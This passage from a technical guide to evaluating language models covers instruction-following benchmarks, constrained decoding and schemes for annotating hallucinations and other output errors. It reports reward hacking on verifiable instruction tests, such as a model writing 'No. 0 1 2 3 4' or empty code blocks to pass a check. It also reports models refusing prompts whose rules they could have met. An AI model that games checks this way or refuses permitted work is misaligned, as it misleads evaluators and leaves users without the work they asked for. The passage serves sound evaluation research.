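| LIFT-Bench | 784 | Up to 80 | 0.90 |

The last score is not comparable with the ComplexIF scores, because LIFT-Bench gives partial credit for each requirement while ComplexIF requires a response to meet them all.

LIFT-Bench tests some of the newest models. In most of its tasks, each requirement applies to one section of the document, for example that the history section must be in German. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.94 and Claude Fable 5 0.88. When the requirements applied to the whole document, the three models scored 0.71, 0.66 and 0.65, even though there were far fewer requirements. The open model Kimi K3 scored higher than all three on the whole-document tasks, at 0.84. The two kinds of task have different topics and outlines, so the gap between them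 does not prove that dividing a prompt into sections would help.

Reasoning helps models meet format requirements but uses many more tokens. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it raised the average length of the Qwen3.5 models' responses from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Evaluators who turn on reasoning should also raise the token limit. Vasileva found that Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit was increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

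### One simple instruction

Models can fail to follow even a single short instruction. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim gave 20 instruction-tuned open models multiple-choice questions and told them to respond with only the label of the correct option. They changed the labels between letters, Arabic numerals and Roman numerals but kept the questions and options the same. The table shows the average share of responses that consisted only of an allowed label, whether or not it was the correct one, on questions with up to ten options.

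| Labels | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| Arabic numerals | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Roman numerals | 44.1% | 56.1% |

None of the gains from examples was statistically significant across the 20 models, but individual models' results changed in both directions. With letters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 15% valid labels to 79%, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 85% to 74%.

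Larger models were not consistently better. Among the Qwen models, the share of valid letters rose from 7% at 3 billion parameters to 97% at 14 billion, then fell to 85% at 72 billion. The Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached about 90%, but the two with 70 billion reached 32% and 16%. With three examples in the prompt, both reached about 70%.

Many of the invalid responses were numerals. Counting these as valid raised the number of models with more than 80% valid responses from seven to 13 without examples and from six to 15 with three examples. A response of "2" may identify the right option but still break the instruction, so it makes sense to record wrong choices and failures to follow the instruction separately. All the models were quantised to 4 bits, which may have made some of them worse at following the instruction, and the study included no commercial models.

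### Many instructions at once

Vasileva tested 15 models on short texts with one to 12 rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or a forbidden word. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every rule in at least half of its responses until the number of rules reached seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

Adding more rules to a prompt reduced compliance with some rules much more than others. Models almost always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only rule, but did so only 54% of the time across all prompts. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule and 90% of the time across all prompts. Avoiding one word requires much less planning than writing a set number of sentences, which a model has to keep track of as it writes.

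Telling models to plan before writing did not help. Letting them check and revise their output, or taking the best of five attempts, helped them follow at most one or two more rules. Five attempts helped much less than if failures had been independent, because models tended to fail the same prompts again.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow in a short essay. Five rules were always the same, including a length range, a number of paragraphs and a closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. Each percentage in the table is the share of 160 essays that met every rule.

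| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

According to the abstract, no model gave a perfect response at 80 rules, but the percentages in the table correspond to four perfect essays out of 800, three by Gemini and one by Qwen 27B. No essay was perfect at 120 or 160 rules.

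If Claude Sonnet 5 had met each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with ten, about 77% of its essays would have been perfect (0.938⁴ ≈ 0.77), but only 24% were. The individual rules must therefore have become harder to meet as more were added, perhaps because the required words left less room for everything else. Xu and colleagues, however, found that the success rate for each requirement stayed roughly level as the number of requirements rose from one to three.

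The format of the rules, whether a bulleted list, plain text, prose or a table, made little consistent difference except with Gemini. With 40 or more rules, Gemini did much worse when they were in prose or a table. Many of the affected outputs contained no essay, only the end of what looks like an internal check of the rules.

### What the tests miss

A response can pass every test and still be useless. For example, "Calais is a port." meets all three requirements for the ferry summary but doesn't mention the ferry.

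Frontier models sometimes do the same. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, compared responses to the same requests with and without an added requirement. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation without the requirement. When the response also had to contain exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the requirement. The average rating from three LLM judges dropped from 9.33 to 2.00 out of 10. Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a requirement is awkward, but a response with exactly five numbers could still have included an explanation.

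Training models on such tests can make the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues used the tests as the reward for five small model setups. On average, the share of prompts on which the models met the requirements rose from 27% to 45%, but their quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0. One model's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. The researchers then changed the reward to favour responses that were also plausible answers to the request without its added requirements. With this reward, the models met the requirements on 35% of prompts and their quality rating was 4.6.

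Vasileva found a similar loophole in a rule that asked for code blocks. In 82% of the responses that passed, the model had written only the marks that open and close a block, with no code between them. GPT-5.5 did this every time it passed. A simple remedy is to test the content too, as LIFT-Bench does. Content requirements make up most of its score, so a perfectly formatted document with no substance scores close to zero. However, an LLM judge checks the content, and its agreement with human annotators was imperfect (an F1 score of 0.73).

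Refusals distort the scores in a different way, because a model that declines to answer usually fails every test, just like one that answers and gets everything wrong. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed, even though it was possible to meet all the rules. The share was 17% for GPT-5.5 and below 1% for the Llama models. Counting refusals separately distinguishes them from failed attempts to follow the rules.

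Sometimes a refusal is the best response, because no response could meet all the requirements. One of Vasileva's deliberately impossible prompts banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". No model passed any of the 444 impossible prompts, but a model that pointed out the conflict scored zero, the same as one that silently dropped a rule. Such conflicts are easy to create by accident. When Vasileva's program combined rules at random, it had to reject about 32% of the sets of four and 98% of the sets of 12 because the rules conflicted. Before blaming a model, an evaluator should write at least one response by hand that passes every test.

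Programs also cannot check instructions about how to do the work. *The Compliance Gap* gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually. The final text may look the same either way, and only a record of the model's actions could show whether it did so.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model writes. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that would break the format and rescales the rest. If the only allowed answers are A, B, C and D, the model cannot answer "2" or "I think it is B".

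This is the most reliable way to fix format failures. It would make every label in Lim and Lim's experiment valid, and it prevents most parsing failures. It also helps with long lists of requirements. If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time, having software guarantee four of them raises the share of fully correct responses from 60% to 74% (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

But a valid answer can still be wrong. If a model gives "The" a probability of 90%, "A" 6%, "C" 3% and "B" 1%, and the software allows only the labels A, B and C, the probability of "A" rises to 60%. Yet the model may have been starting a phrase such as "A closer look at the options" rather than choosing option A. Valid JSON can also contain an invented date or an answer copied from a demonstration. The software cannot enforce a tone or make a summary useful, and an output that reaches the token limit may lack its closing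 bracket.

Constrained decoding can also hide useful information. In FLARE, it would have replaced the sensible answer "None" with one of the six types of manipulation, and the output would have looked like an ordinary classification. Adding a "none of these" label solves that problem. Vasileva leaves open whether enforcing some rules externally helps a model follow the others. Running the same prompts with and without the constraint would test this for a given task, and the unconstrained run would also show how often the model ignores the format.

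## Marking unsupported content

An output that copies nothing and meets every stated requirement can still contain claims that its source does not support. Word counts and format checks cannot find these claims, so somebody has to compare the output with the source. The resulting rate of unsupported content depends heavily on what they count.

### Why a model adds to a source it has

Models invent details even when the text they need is in the prompt. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) notes that a model given the relevant evidence may still ignore it, distort it or overgeneralise from it.

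One explanation is that models learn from their training data to add unsupported content. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, annotators checked 500 one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written as introductions to news articles. In 76.9% of the summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word that the article did not support. Journalists can add what they know about a story, but a model trained on these articles and summaries learns to add details without having that knowledge.

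Imitation explains only part of the unsupported content that models produce. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied conversations in which one speaker was supposed to draw on a short text. Two linguists found unsupported content in 62% of 200 replies written by people. After training on these conversations, GPT-2 produced it in 81% of its replies. A model designed to stay closer to the text produced it in 36%, but 42% of that model's replies did not fit the conversation, mostly because they copied large parts of the text.

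Models may also hallucinate because they guess when they are uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes questions that leave out whom or what they refer to. Of 471 attempted answers to underspecified prompts, only 27 mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. When models answered without being told what the question referred to, they were wrong 52% of the time. Three quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge, so an annotator cannot rely on words like "probably" to find guesses.

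The two explanations, guessing and imitation, can both be true. Guessing fits best when a task requires a detail that the source lacks, such as a restaurant's opening hours. Imitation could also explain additions that nobody asked for.

### The procedure

Marking unsupported content takes five steps:

1. Decide which text counts as the source.
2. Split the output into units, such as sentences or single claims.
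3. Search the source for evidence for or against each unit.
4. Label the unit.
5. Record the evidence, or the places searched if there was none.

For the ferry prompt, the source is the note about the ferry, without the instruction or the two demonstrations. If a prompt contains no source, the evaluator has to choose one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked biographies against Wikipedia, while *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) checked answers against web pages. The choice of source can decide the label, since Wikipedia supports "Calais is in France" but the ferry note does not.

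Finding the evidence takes the most time, according to *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025). Searching the source for the output's exact words often fails because modern models rephrase heavily. The annotation tool in *FaithBench* (2024) therefore highlights the source sentences closest in meaning to a selected span.

### Whole outputs, sentences, claims and spans

A label for the whole output shows whether it contains any unsupported content, but not how much or where. In a pilot study for *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) tried having annotators rate whole summaries. The annotators agreed with each other less than when they judged single sentences, so the researchers switched to sentences.

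A sentence can still mix supported and unsupported content. Min and colleagues found this in 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT, so they split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. InstructGPT made the first split, one group of people corrected it, and another group checked each statement. Biographies averaged 26 to 41 statements, depending on the model, and annotation cost $4 per biography.

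Marking spans shows which words are wrong, which helps anyone correcting the text. Mishra and colleagues' annotators took about ten minutes per response, at a cost of $3.50. Annotators also agree less on exact spans than on whether a response contains an error.

The smallest unit to mark is the token. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) use language models to label every token in solutions to mathematics problems. These models sometimes reword the passages they mark, so another model has to match each passage to the original text.

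The choice of unit can change which model looks better. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark spans in nearly 18,000 responses from six models, which all received the same 2,965 inputs. The table shows rates calculated from their counts for five of the models.

| Model | Responses with at least one marked span | Marked spans per response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.9% | 1.20 |
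| Llama-2-7B | 61.8% | 1.11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.6% | 1.28 |
| GPT-4 | 13.7% | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.5% | 0.18 |

Llama-2-13B had fewer faulty responses than either of the 7-billion-parameter models but the largest number of marked spans. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo also ranked in a different order on the two measures, although the differences between them were small.

Whole-output rates also rise with length, because each extra claim, like each extra requirement, is another chance of an error. Niu and colleagues correct for length by counting spans per hundred words. *AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) instead divides by the number of facts in a summary, which is fairer to a model that states more facts in fewer words.

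Annotators should read outputs to the end. Min and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of biographies, and Niu and colleagues found the same in answers and news summaries.

### The main schemes

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) uses a scheme from a 2024 study by Kasner and Dušek, designed for texts that describe structured data, such as weather data. The comparison table compares it with five older schemes. One of these is by Mishra and colleagues, who built an error detector called FAVA around it.

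| Scheme | Source | Unit | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* | News article | Span | Intrinsic, extrinsic |
| FRANK | News article | Sentence | Seven types of error |
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Claim | Supported, Not-supported, Irrelevant |
| RAGTruth | Text or data in the prompt | Span | Evident or subtle conflict, evident or subtle baseless information |
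| FAVA | Web pages | Span | Entity, relation, sentence, invented, subjective, unverifiable |
| Song and colleagues | Structured data | Span | Incorrect, Not Checkable, Misleading, Other |

The 2020 split between intrinsic and extrinsic errors resembles the later split between contradictions and additions, but the two do not match exactly. One summary in the 2020 study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentioned Khan and the office of mayor but did not confirm that he had held it. In that study, the error counts as intrinsic because it misuses material from the article. Under Song and colleagues' scheme, it would probably be Not Checkable, since the article does not contradict it.

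In FRANK, annotators first decide whether a sentence is factual and, if it isn't, what kind of error it contains. These invented examples apply its seven categories to the ferry note.

| FRANK category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or relation | The ferry sank on Tuesday morning. |
| Entity | The person, place or thing | The ferry from Dover to Ostend did not sail. |
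| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The ferry sailed again at 16:00. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | High winds stopped the ferry. They sailed again at 14:00. |
| Discourse link | The order or cause of events | The ferry did not sail, which caused high winds. |
| Out of article | The source does not mention it | 300 passengers waited in the terminal. |
| Grammar | The sentence makes no sense | The ferry winds did because Tuesday. |

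FAVA builds on FRANK but covers answers that have no source in the prompt. Its labels depend partly on how an editor could fix the error. If changing one name or date makes the sentence true, the error is an entity error. If the whole statement is false and no small edit can fix it, it is a sentence error. A claim about something that does not exist is an invented error. A claim is unverifiable if the web has no evidence for or against it, though it may be true. Under this scheme, 60% of ChatGPT's responses and 70% of Llama-2-7B's contained at least one error. The scheme excludes mistakes in arithmetic and logic.

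RAGTruth separates conflicts with the source from baseless additions and labels each as evident or subtle. In one example, the source recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The model's output gave weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best pictures, which is an evident conflict even though both numbers appear in the source.

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a detection method on RAGTruth's question-answering responses and counts a response as hallucinated if it has any marked span. A response with one subtle addition therefore counts the same as one with several evident contradictions.

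FActScore, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) reimplements as open-source software, is the share of claims that the chosen source supports:

> FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

Irrelevant claims lower this score as much as unsupported ones, so subtracting it from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. PerplexityAI, a search-based system, scored 71.5% in the original study. Irrelevant claims accounted for 16.3 of the remaining 28.5 percentage points, and unsupported claims for only 12.2. The score also leaves out refusals and missing information, so a model can improve it by writing fewer, safer claims.

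In Song and colleagues' scheme, Incorrect means that the data contradicts the text, and Not Checkable means that the data neither confirms nor contradicts it. Misleading covers wording that suggests something wrong without stating it, such as "used to be an actor" for someone who may still be one. Other includes bad grammar, irrelevant remarks and repetition, so an evaluator should not count it as unsupported content.

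Separating the first two labels helps identify what a model does wrong. Song and colleagues' best small model added only 0.05 uncheckable details per output but contradicted the data 1.13 times per output.

### One output under two schemes

Suppose the ferry prompt had asked for a short summary and the model had written:

> High winds stopped the popular ferry from Dover to Calais, France, on Tuesday morning. It sailed again at 16:00. This summary is based on the note.

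| Span | RAGTruth | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| popular | Subtle baseless information | Not Checkable |
| France | Evident baseless information, possibly true | Not Checkable |
| 16:00 | Evident conflict | Incorrect |
| This summary is based on the note. | No error | Other |

RAGTruth gives three errors and the data-to-text scheme gives four, because only the latter penalises the superfluous last sentence.

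The choice of unit makes a bigger difference. The first two sentences contain ten claims: the ferry stopped, high winds caused this, the ferry is popular, it leaves from Dover, it goes to Calais, Calais is in France, the ferry stopped on Tuesday, it stopped in the morning, it sailed again, and it sailed again at 16:00. Only the last contradicts the note, and two others have no support in it.

| Unit | Contradicted by the note | Contradicted or not mentioned |
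|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Sentences with claims | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Outputs | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The same text could therefore support a report that this model "hallucinates 10% of the time" or one that it "hallucinates 100% of the time." A rate needs to be reported with its unit and its definition of an error.

### True additions

Reed, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Jurassic is (almost) All You Need*, used few-shot prompts to turn facts from a database into conversational replies. They compared GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) with Jurassic-1 (178 billion). Annotators marked true additions as "good" hallucinations and false ones as "bad". In one good hallucination, Jurassic-1 was given only the fact that the series *Elementary* passes the Bechdel test, and it correctly explained what the test is. In a bad one, GPT-Neo named Stephen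 King as the author of *The Black Cauldron*, which Lloyd Alexander wrote.

| Replies about video games | Good hallucinations | Bad hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 16% | 12% |
| Jurassic-1 | 29% | 2% |

If only false additions count, Jurassic-1 is clearly better. If every unsupported addition counts, it comes out slightly worse, with at least 29% of replies affected against at most 28% for GPT-Neo. (The exact totals depend on how many replies contain both kinds.)

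Content that a model adds to its source is risky to rely on, even where true additions would be welcome. In the 2020 summarisation study, over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false. The share is probably lower for today's models, which encode more facts. RAGTruth marks a possibly true addition as a hallucination but also tags it "implicit_true", so that evaluators can include or exclude such cases later.

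Annotators can also misjudge what is true. Reed and colleagues label GPT-Neo's claim that Peter Capaldi is an actor a bad hallucination because he wrote and directed the film in question, but he is also a well-known actor. They also accept as good the claim that the country singer Kellie Pickler is a rapper, without giving evidence for it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* guards against such mistakes by requiring a web address from a reliable source whenever a label depends on outside knowledge.

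### Paraphrase and inference

A claim can be supported without using the source's words. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentioned three fugitives, although the number "three" did not appear in the article. The 2020 study likewise does not mark paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as unsupported.

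A useful test is whether the claim must be true if the source is true. "The ferry sailed again in the afternoon" passes because 14:00 is in the afternoon. "Passengers were frustrated" fails because the note does not establish it, even though it is likely. It would be subtle baseless information under RAGTruth's categories.

Many cases are unclear. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), annotators were split on 29% to 32% of outputs. Labeling schemes handle doubt differently. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prompts a model to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, while Song and colleagues tell their judges not to be too strict and to accept rounded values. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* has separate labels for ambiguous sentences and for those that need outside knowledge. Separate labels are better for most evaluations because they let evaluators calculate the rate of unsupported content under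 both a strict and a lenient rule.

### When the source is silent

If a form asks for injuries and the model writes "none", a reader will conclude that nobody was hurt. The ferry note does not mention injuries, so it does not support that answer, and the correct entry is "not stated".

Niu and colleagues found that when a field such as outdoor seating was empty in a restaurant's data, some models wrote that the restaurant had none. They labelled these statements as evident baseless information, because the data normally used "No" or "False" for a real negative. They also tagged the statements "due_to_null" so that evaluators who read empty fields differently can remove them from the count.

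If a source should be complete, the absence of a fact can count as evidence against a claim. Min and colleagues rejected a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's page mentioned it. But in a sample of 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled as unsupported, 10% were annotation errors, typically because the person's own page left out the information. In one case, another Wikipedia page confirmed the claim. The evaluator should therefore decide before annotation whether the source is complete enough to treat claims it doesn't mention as false.

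If the summary leaves out that the ferry sailed again, it may be poor, but it contains no unsupported content. Song and colleagues explicitly tell annotators not to mark omissions.

### Facts copied from a demonstration

Most of these schemes do not cover content that the model takes from a demonstration in a few-shot prompt. Suppose the model writes, "High winds stopped the Dover–Calais ferry, which will sail again from Monday," but "Monday" comes from the demonstration about Cork's library. An annotator who treats the whole prompt as the source will find "Monday" there and may accept the claim. If only the ferry note counts as the source, the claim contradicts it.

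In an example from Reed and colleagues, one of the two demonstrations read, "I heard Felix Silla starred in a good movie, called Planet of the Apes." Given facts about the television series *Psych*, GPT-Neo wrote, "I heard James Roday starred in a good movie, called Psych." They point out that the reply omits Roday's role, but not that it calls the series a movie.

The demonstration itself contained unsupported content, since the data listed Silla as a cast member but included nothing to support calling the film good. Demonstrations like this show the model that additions are acceptable, much as the BBC summaries did in training. Evaluators should mark the demonstrations with the same scheme as the outputs and correct any unsupported claims in them before the run.

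A copied fact should get two labels, one for unsupported content and one for demonstration copying, because the fix may be to change the prompt rather than the model. The test for copied labels works here too. If changing "Monday" to "Thursday" in the library example also changes the day in the ferry summary, the model has probably copied it.

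## Writing one annotation scheme for all the failures

One output can repeat itself, ignore the instruction and invent a fact. An evaluator who checks for each failure in a separate pass cannot easily tell how many outputs failed or which failures occur together. With a single annotation scheme, an annotator reads each output once and records every failure in it. No published scheme covers all the failures of few-shot prompting, but several show which rules such a scheme needs.

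### SCARECROW, the historical model

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) introduced SCARECROW, a scheme for marking whatever a reader finds wrong with a paragraph. GPT-3 and three smaller models continued the opening sentences of news articles. Crowd workers then marked problems without knowing whether a model or a journalist had written the text.

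| SCARECROW category | What workers marked |
|---|---|
| Grammar and Usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words |
| Off-Prompt | Text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it |
| Redundant | Repeated words, ideas or topics |
| Self-Contradiction | Text that contradicts an earlier part of the output |
| Incoherent | Confusing text that fits none of the categories above |
| Bad Math | Wrong calculations or conversions |
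| Encyclopedic | Facts that the worker knows to be wrong |
| Commonsense | Claims that clash with everyday knowledge |
| Needs Google | Claims that the worker would have to look up |
| Technical Jargon | Text that takes expertise to understand |

The last two are "reader issues" rather than errors. Workers did not look anything up, so Needs Google covers both true and false claims, and human-written articles had the most of them.

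The researchers drafted the categories from linguistic analysis and from errors they had seen, then refined them in pilot studies in which 30 workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs. For the main study, they paid each worker $40 to complete a training course with a test, and accepted those who scored at least 90 out of 100.

Workers selected the smallest span that contained a problem, even if that was a single word. They gave the span one label, explained the problem and rated its severity from 1 (almost no effect) to 3 (very difficult to understand). If a stretch of text had two problems, they marked two overlapping spans. Small spans record exactly where each problem is, and an evaluator can still convert them to sentence-level labels later.

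Individual workers missed many errors, so ten of them read each paragraph, at $3.50 per reading. They marked 41,862 spans in 1,308 paragraphs.

The researchers compared models by how much of their text was marked as errors. Decoding affected this more than they expected. With greedy decoding, GPT-3 did worse than the much smaller GPT-2 XL, which used sampling. With a frequency penalty added, GPT-3 with greedy decoding did about as well as the journalists. Repetition probably explains much of the change. Without a penalty, less random settings produced more Redundant text but less Off-Prompt text.

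GPT-3's best text was still worse than the journalists'. Annotators who expect errors will mark some in good text too. One of the researchers checked 80 marked errors from each source and found that about 48% of GPT-3's were real, compared with 9% of the journalists', after weighting by how common each error type was. If annotators had marked equal numbers of errors in both, GPT-3 would have made about five times as many real ones.

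One failure can also hide another. GPT-2 Small, the weakest model, contradicted itself less than most of the others. The researchers suspect that its text was too incoherent to contain many claims clear enough to contradict.

SCARECROW needs changes to work for few-shot prompts, because its own prompts contain no instructions that a model could ignore and no demonstrations that it could copy. Its Off-Prompt category also combines two failures that need different remedies. In a summary of the ferry note, text on an unrelated subject suggests that the model did a different task, while a wrong sailing time is unsupported content.

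### Errors in 33 emergency records

*Evaluation Framework of Large Language Models in Medical Documentation* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme designed for a single task, writing emergency department records. At a competition in Seoul, 52 participants, alone or in pairs, wrote prompts for turning a fictional patient's triage record, conversation with a doctor, and examination results into such a record. HyperCLOVA X, a model specialised in Korean, produced one record from each of 33 prompts.

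The researchers grouped the errors they saw into seven types and counted them in each part of the record, such as vital signs or treatment plan. Four doctors separately rated every record from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, accuracy, structure, conciseness and clinical validity. The table shows how the number of errors of each type correlated with the doctors' total score. A negative correlation means that records with more of these errors tended to score lower. The last column gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the sample size.

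| Error type | Example | Errors | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid generation | "Smoking: none" when the source does not mention smoking | 75 | 0.114 | −0.24 to 0.44 |
| Structural malformation | An extra section on how the patient arrived | 62 | −0.654 | −0.81 to −0.40 |
| Nongeneration | No date for the start of the pain | 31 | 0.138 | −0.22 to 0.46 |
| Prompt echoing | "Include a structured history of past surgeries" left in the record | 17 | −0.022 | −0.36 to 0.32 |
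| Information error | A blood pressure of 124/78 instead of 125/79 | 15 | −0.182 | −0.49 to 0.17 |
| Contents misplacement | Allergies under the wrong heading | 11 | 0.110 | −0.24 to 0.44 |
| Typo | "Abdominal pang" | 1 | 0.073 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The total number of errors had a correlation of −0.633 with the score. Structural errors probably account for most of this correlation, since no other type was clearly related to the score.

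Invalid generation made up 35% of the 212 errors but barely correlated with the doctors' scores, even though their accuracy criterion explicitly covered hallucinations. Seo and colleagues suggest that the doctors overlooked these errors because people often make the same mistake when writing records, entering "None" instead of "Unknown" for something nobody asked about or examined. Another possible reason is that a correlation depends on differences between records. If nearly every record contained two or three of these additions, they could have lowered all the scores without producing a correlation.

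Some of the additions could be harmful even though the doctors tolerated them. "Smoking: none" may not matter for a patient with abdominal pain, but "Allergies: none" could be dangerous if nobody asked about allergies. An evaluator should therefore rate the severity of each error directly instead of inferring it from an overall score.

A sample of 33 is enough to show that structural errors went with clearly lower scores, but too small to show that the other types had no effect. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.47, so it would often miss a moderate one. The result for prompt echoing is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. The study also counted errors in each part of a record, so a few records could account for all 17 echoes.

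Three parts of the record (differential diagnosis, diagnosis plan and treatment plan) each had nine errors and a correlation of exactly −0.698. The same records probably had errors in all three parts, which would make this one finding instead of three.

The definitions overlap too. A missing treatment plan fits nongeneration, defined as leaving out necessary items, but the definition of structural malformation also includes missing items. Two careful annotators could agree on what is wrong with every record and still report different totals for these types.

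### REPA and separate judgements

In *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) asked annotators about each error type separately, so choosing one label did not rule out another. They collected 1,003 requests in Russian and two responses to each, drawn from six open models. Three annotators compared the responses on ten error types, including request following, factuality, repetition, refusal and sudden interruption. For each type, they chose "A is better", "B is better", "both are good" or "both are bad". A response that repeats a false statement can therefore be judged worse on both factuality and repetition.

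Under the guidelines, a single error makes a response bad, so a response that repeats one phrase would count the same as one that loops for 3,000 tokens. But for repetition, annotators judge which response contains fewer repetitions, so some might reasonably prefer the first. A response fails at request following only if it is unrelated to the request, so a summary that is two words too long would pass.

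| | SCARECROW | Seo and colleagues | REPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Span | Part of a record | Pair of responses |
| Unsupported content | Encyclopedic, Commonsense, some Off-Prompt | Invalid generation, information error | Factuality |
| Repetition | Redundant | No label | Repetition |
| Prompt echo | No label | Prompt echoing | No label |
| Other instruction-ignoring | Some Off-Prompt | Structural malformation, nongeneration | Request following |
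| Severity | Three levels | None | None |

None of the three has a label for demonstration copying.

### From a pilot sample to definitions

A new scheme starts with a pilot sample from every model and prompt in the study; fifty to a hundred outputs are usually manageable. The evaluator describes each problem in a few words without a fixed list, a method called open coding, and compares each new case with earlier ones to decide which descriptions to merge or split. *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations by AI agents, drafted its categories this way. The evaluator then groups the descriptions into a few broader labels. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) did this once further errors brought no new descriptions, and ended with seven categories.

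Pilots also show which labels annotators have trouble using. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had people mark errors in computer-written basketball reports. They dropped the label "Incorrect referring expression" because some annotators struggled to understand it. Some also chose "Other" for errors that had their own label, so the final instructions allowed it only as a last resort. A comment box for unlisted errors, as in REPA, is a good alternative to "Other" because annotators have to describe the problem.

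Some outputs are too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors. Thomson and Reiter considered a "Nonsense" label for them but rejected it as hard to define. For machine translation, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) added a "Non-translation" label after a pilot, in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, for entire segments that are too garbled to analyse. Such a label is worth having if a pilot of the new scheme contains more than an occasional garbled output, for example because a base model ran at a high temperature.

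Each label needs a definition, an example that fits and a near-miss, which is a case that seems to fit but does not. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) uses a similar format, with a definition, clarifications of what the label includes and excludes, and positive and negative examples. Near-misses settle the cases that people disagree about. For example, the guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) count a false claim as a hallucination if it is stated as fact, but as just an error if it is stated with uncertainty.

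The scheme also needs a rule for counting errors. If a report gives one player's name with another player's points and rebounds, an annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors, which in this case is the wrong name.

At least two people then test the scheme by labeling the same new outputs and discussing every disagreement. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), early agreement was only 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. Agreement in the final coding was 0.72 for failures from published papers and 0.81 for failures from GitHub. These later figures measure agreement between a person and a language model, so they do not show how much revising the scheme helped.

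Language models can help find the cases worth discussing. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models apply an early set of definitions to 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. Experts labelled cases where the models strongly disagreed and explained their labels. A model then used the labels and explanations to rewrite the definitions. Models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time with the new definitions, compared with 57.8% with definitions the experts had revised by hand over six months. The test measured only how well models applied the definitions, and people might do better with the experts' version.

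### Label order, multiple labels and severity

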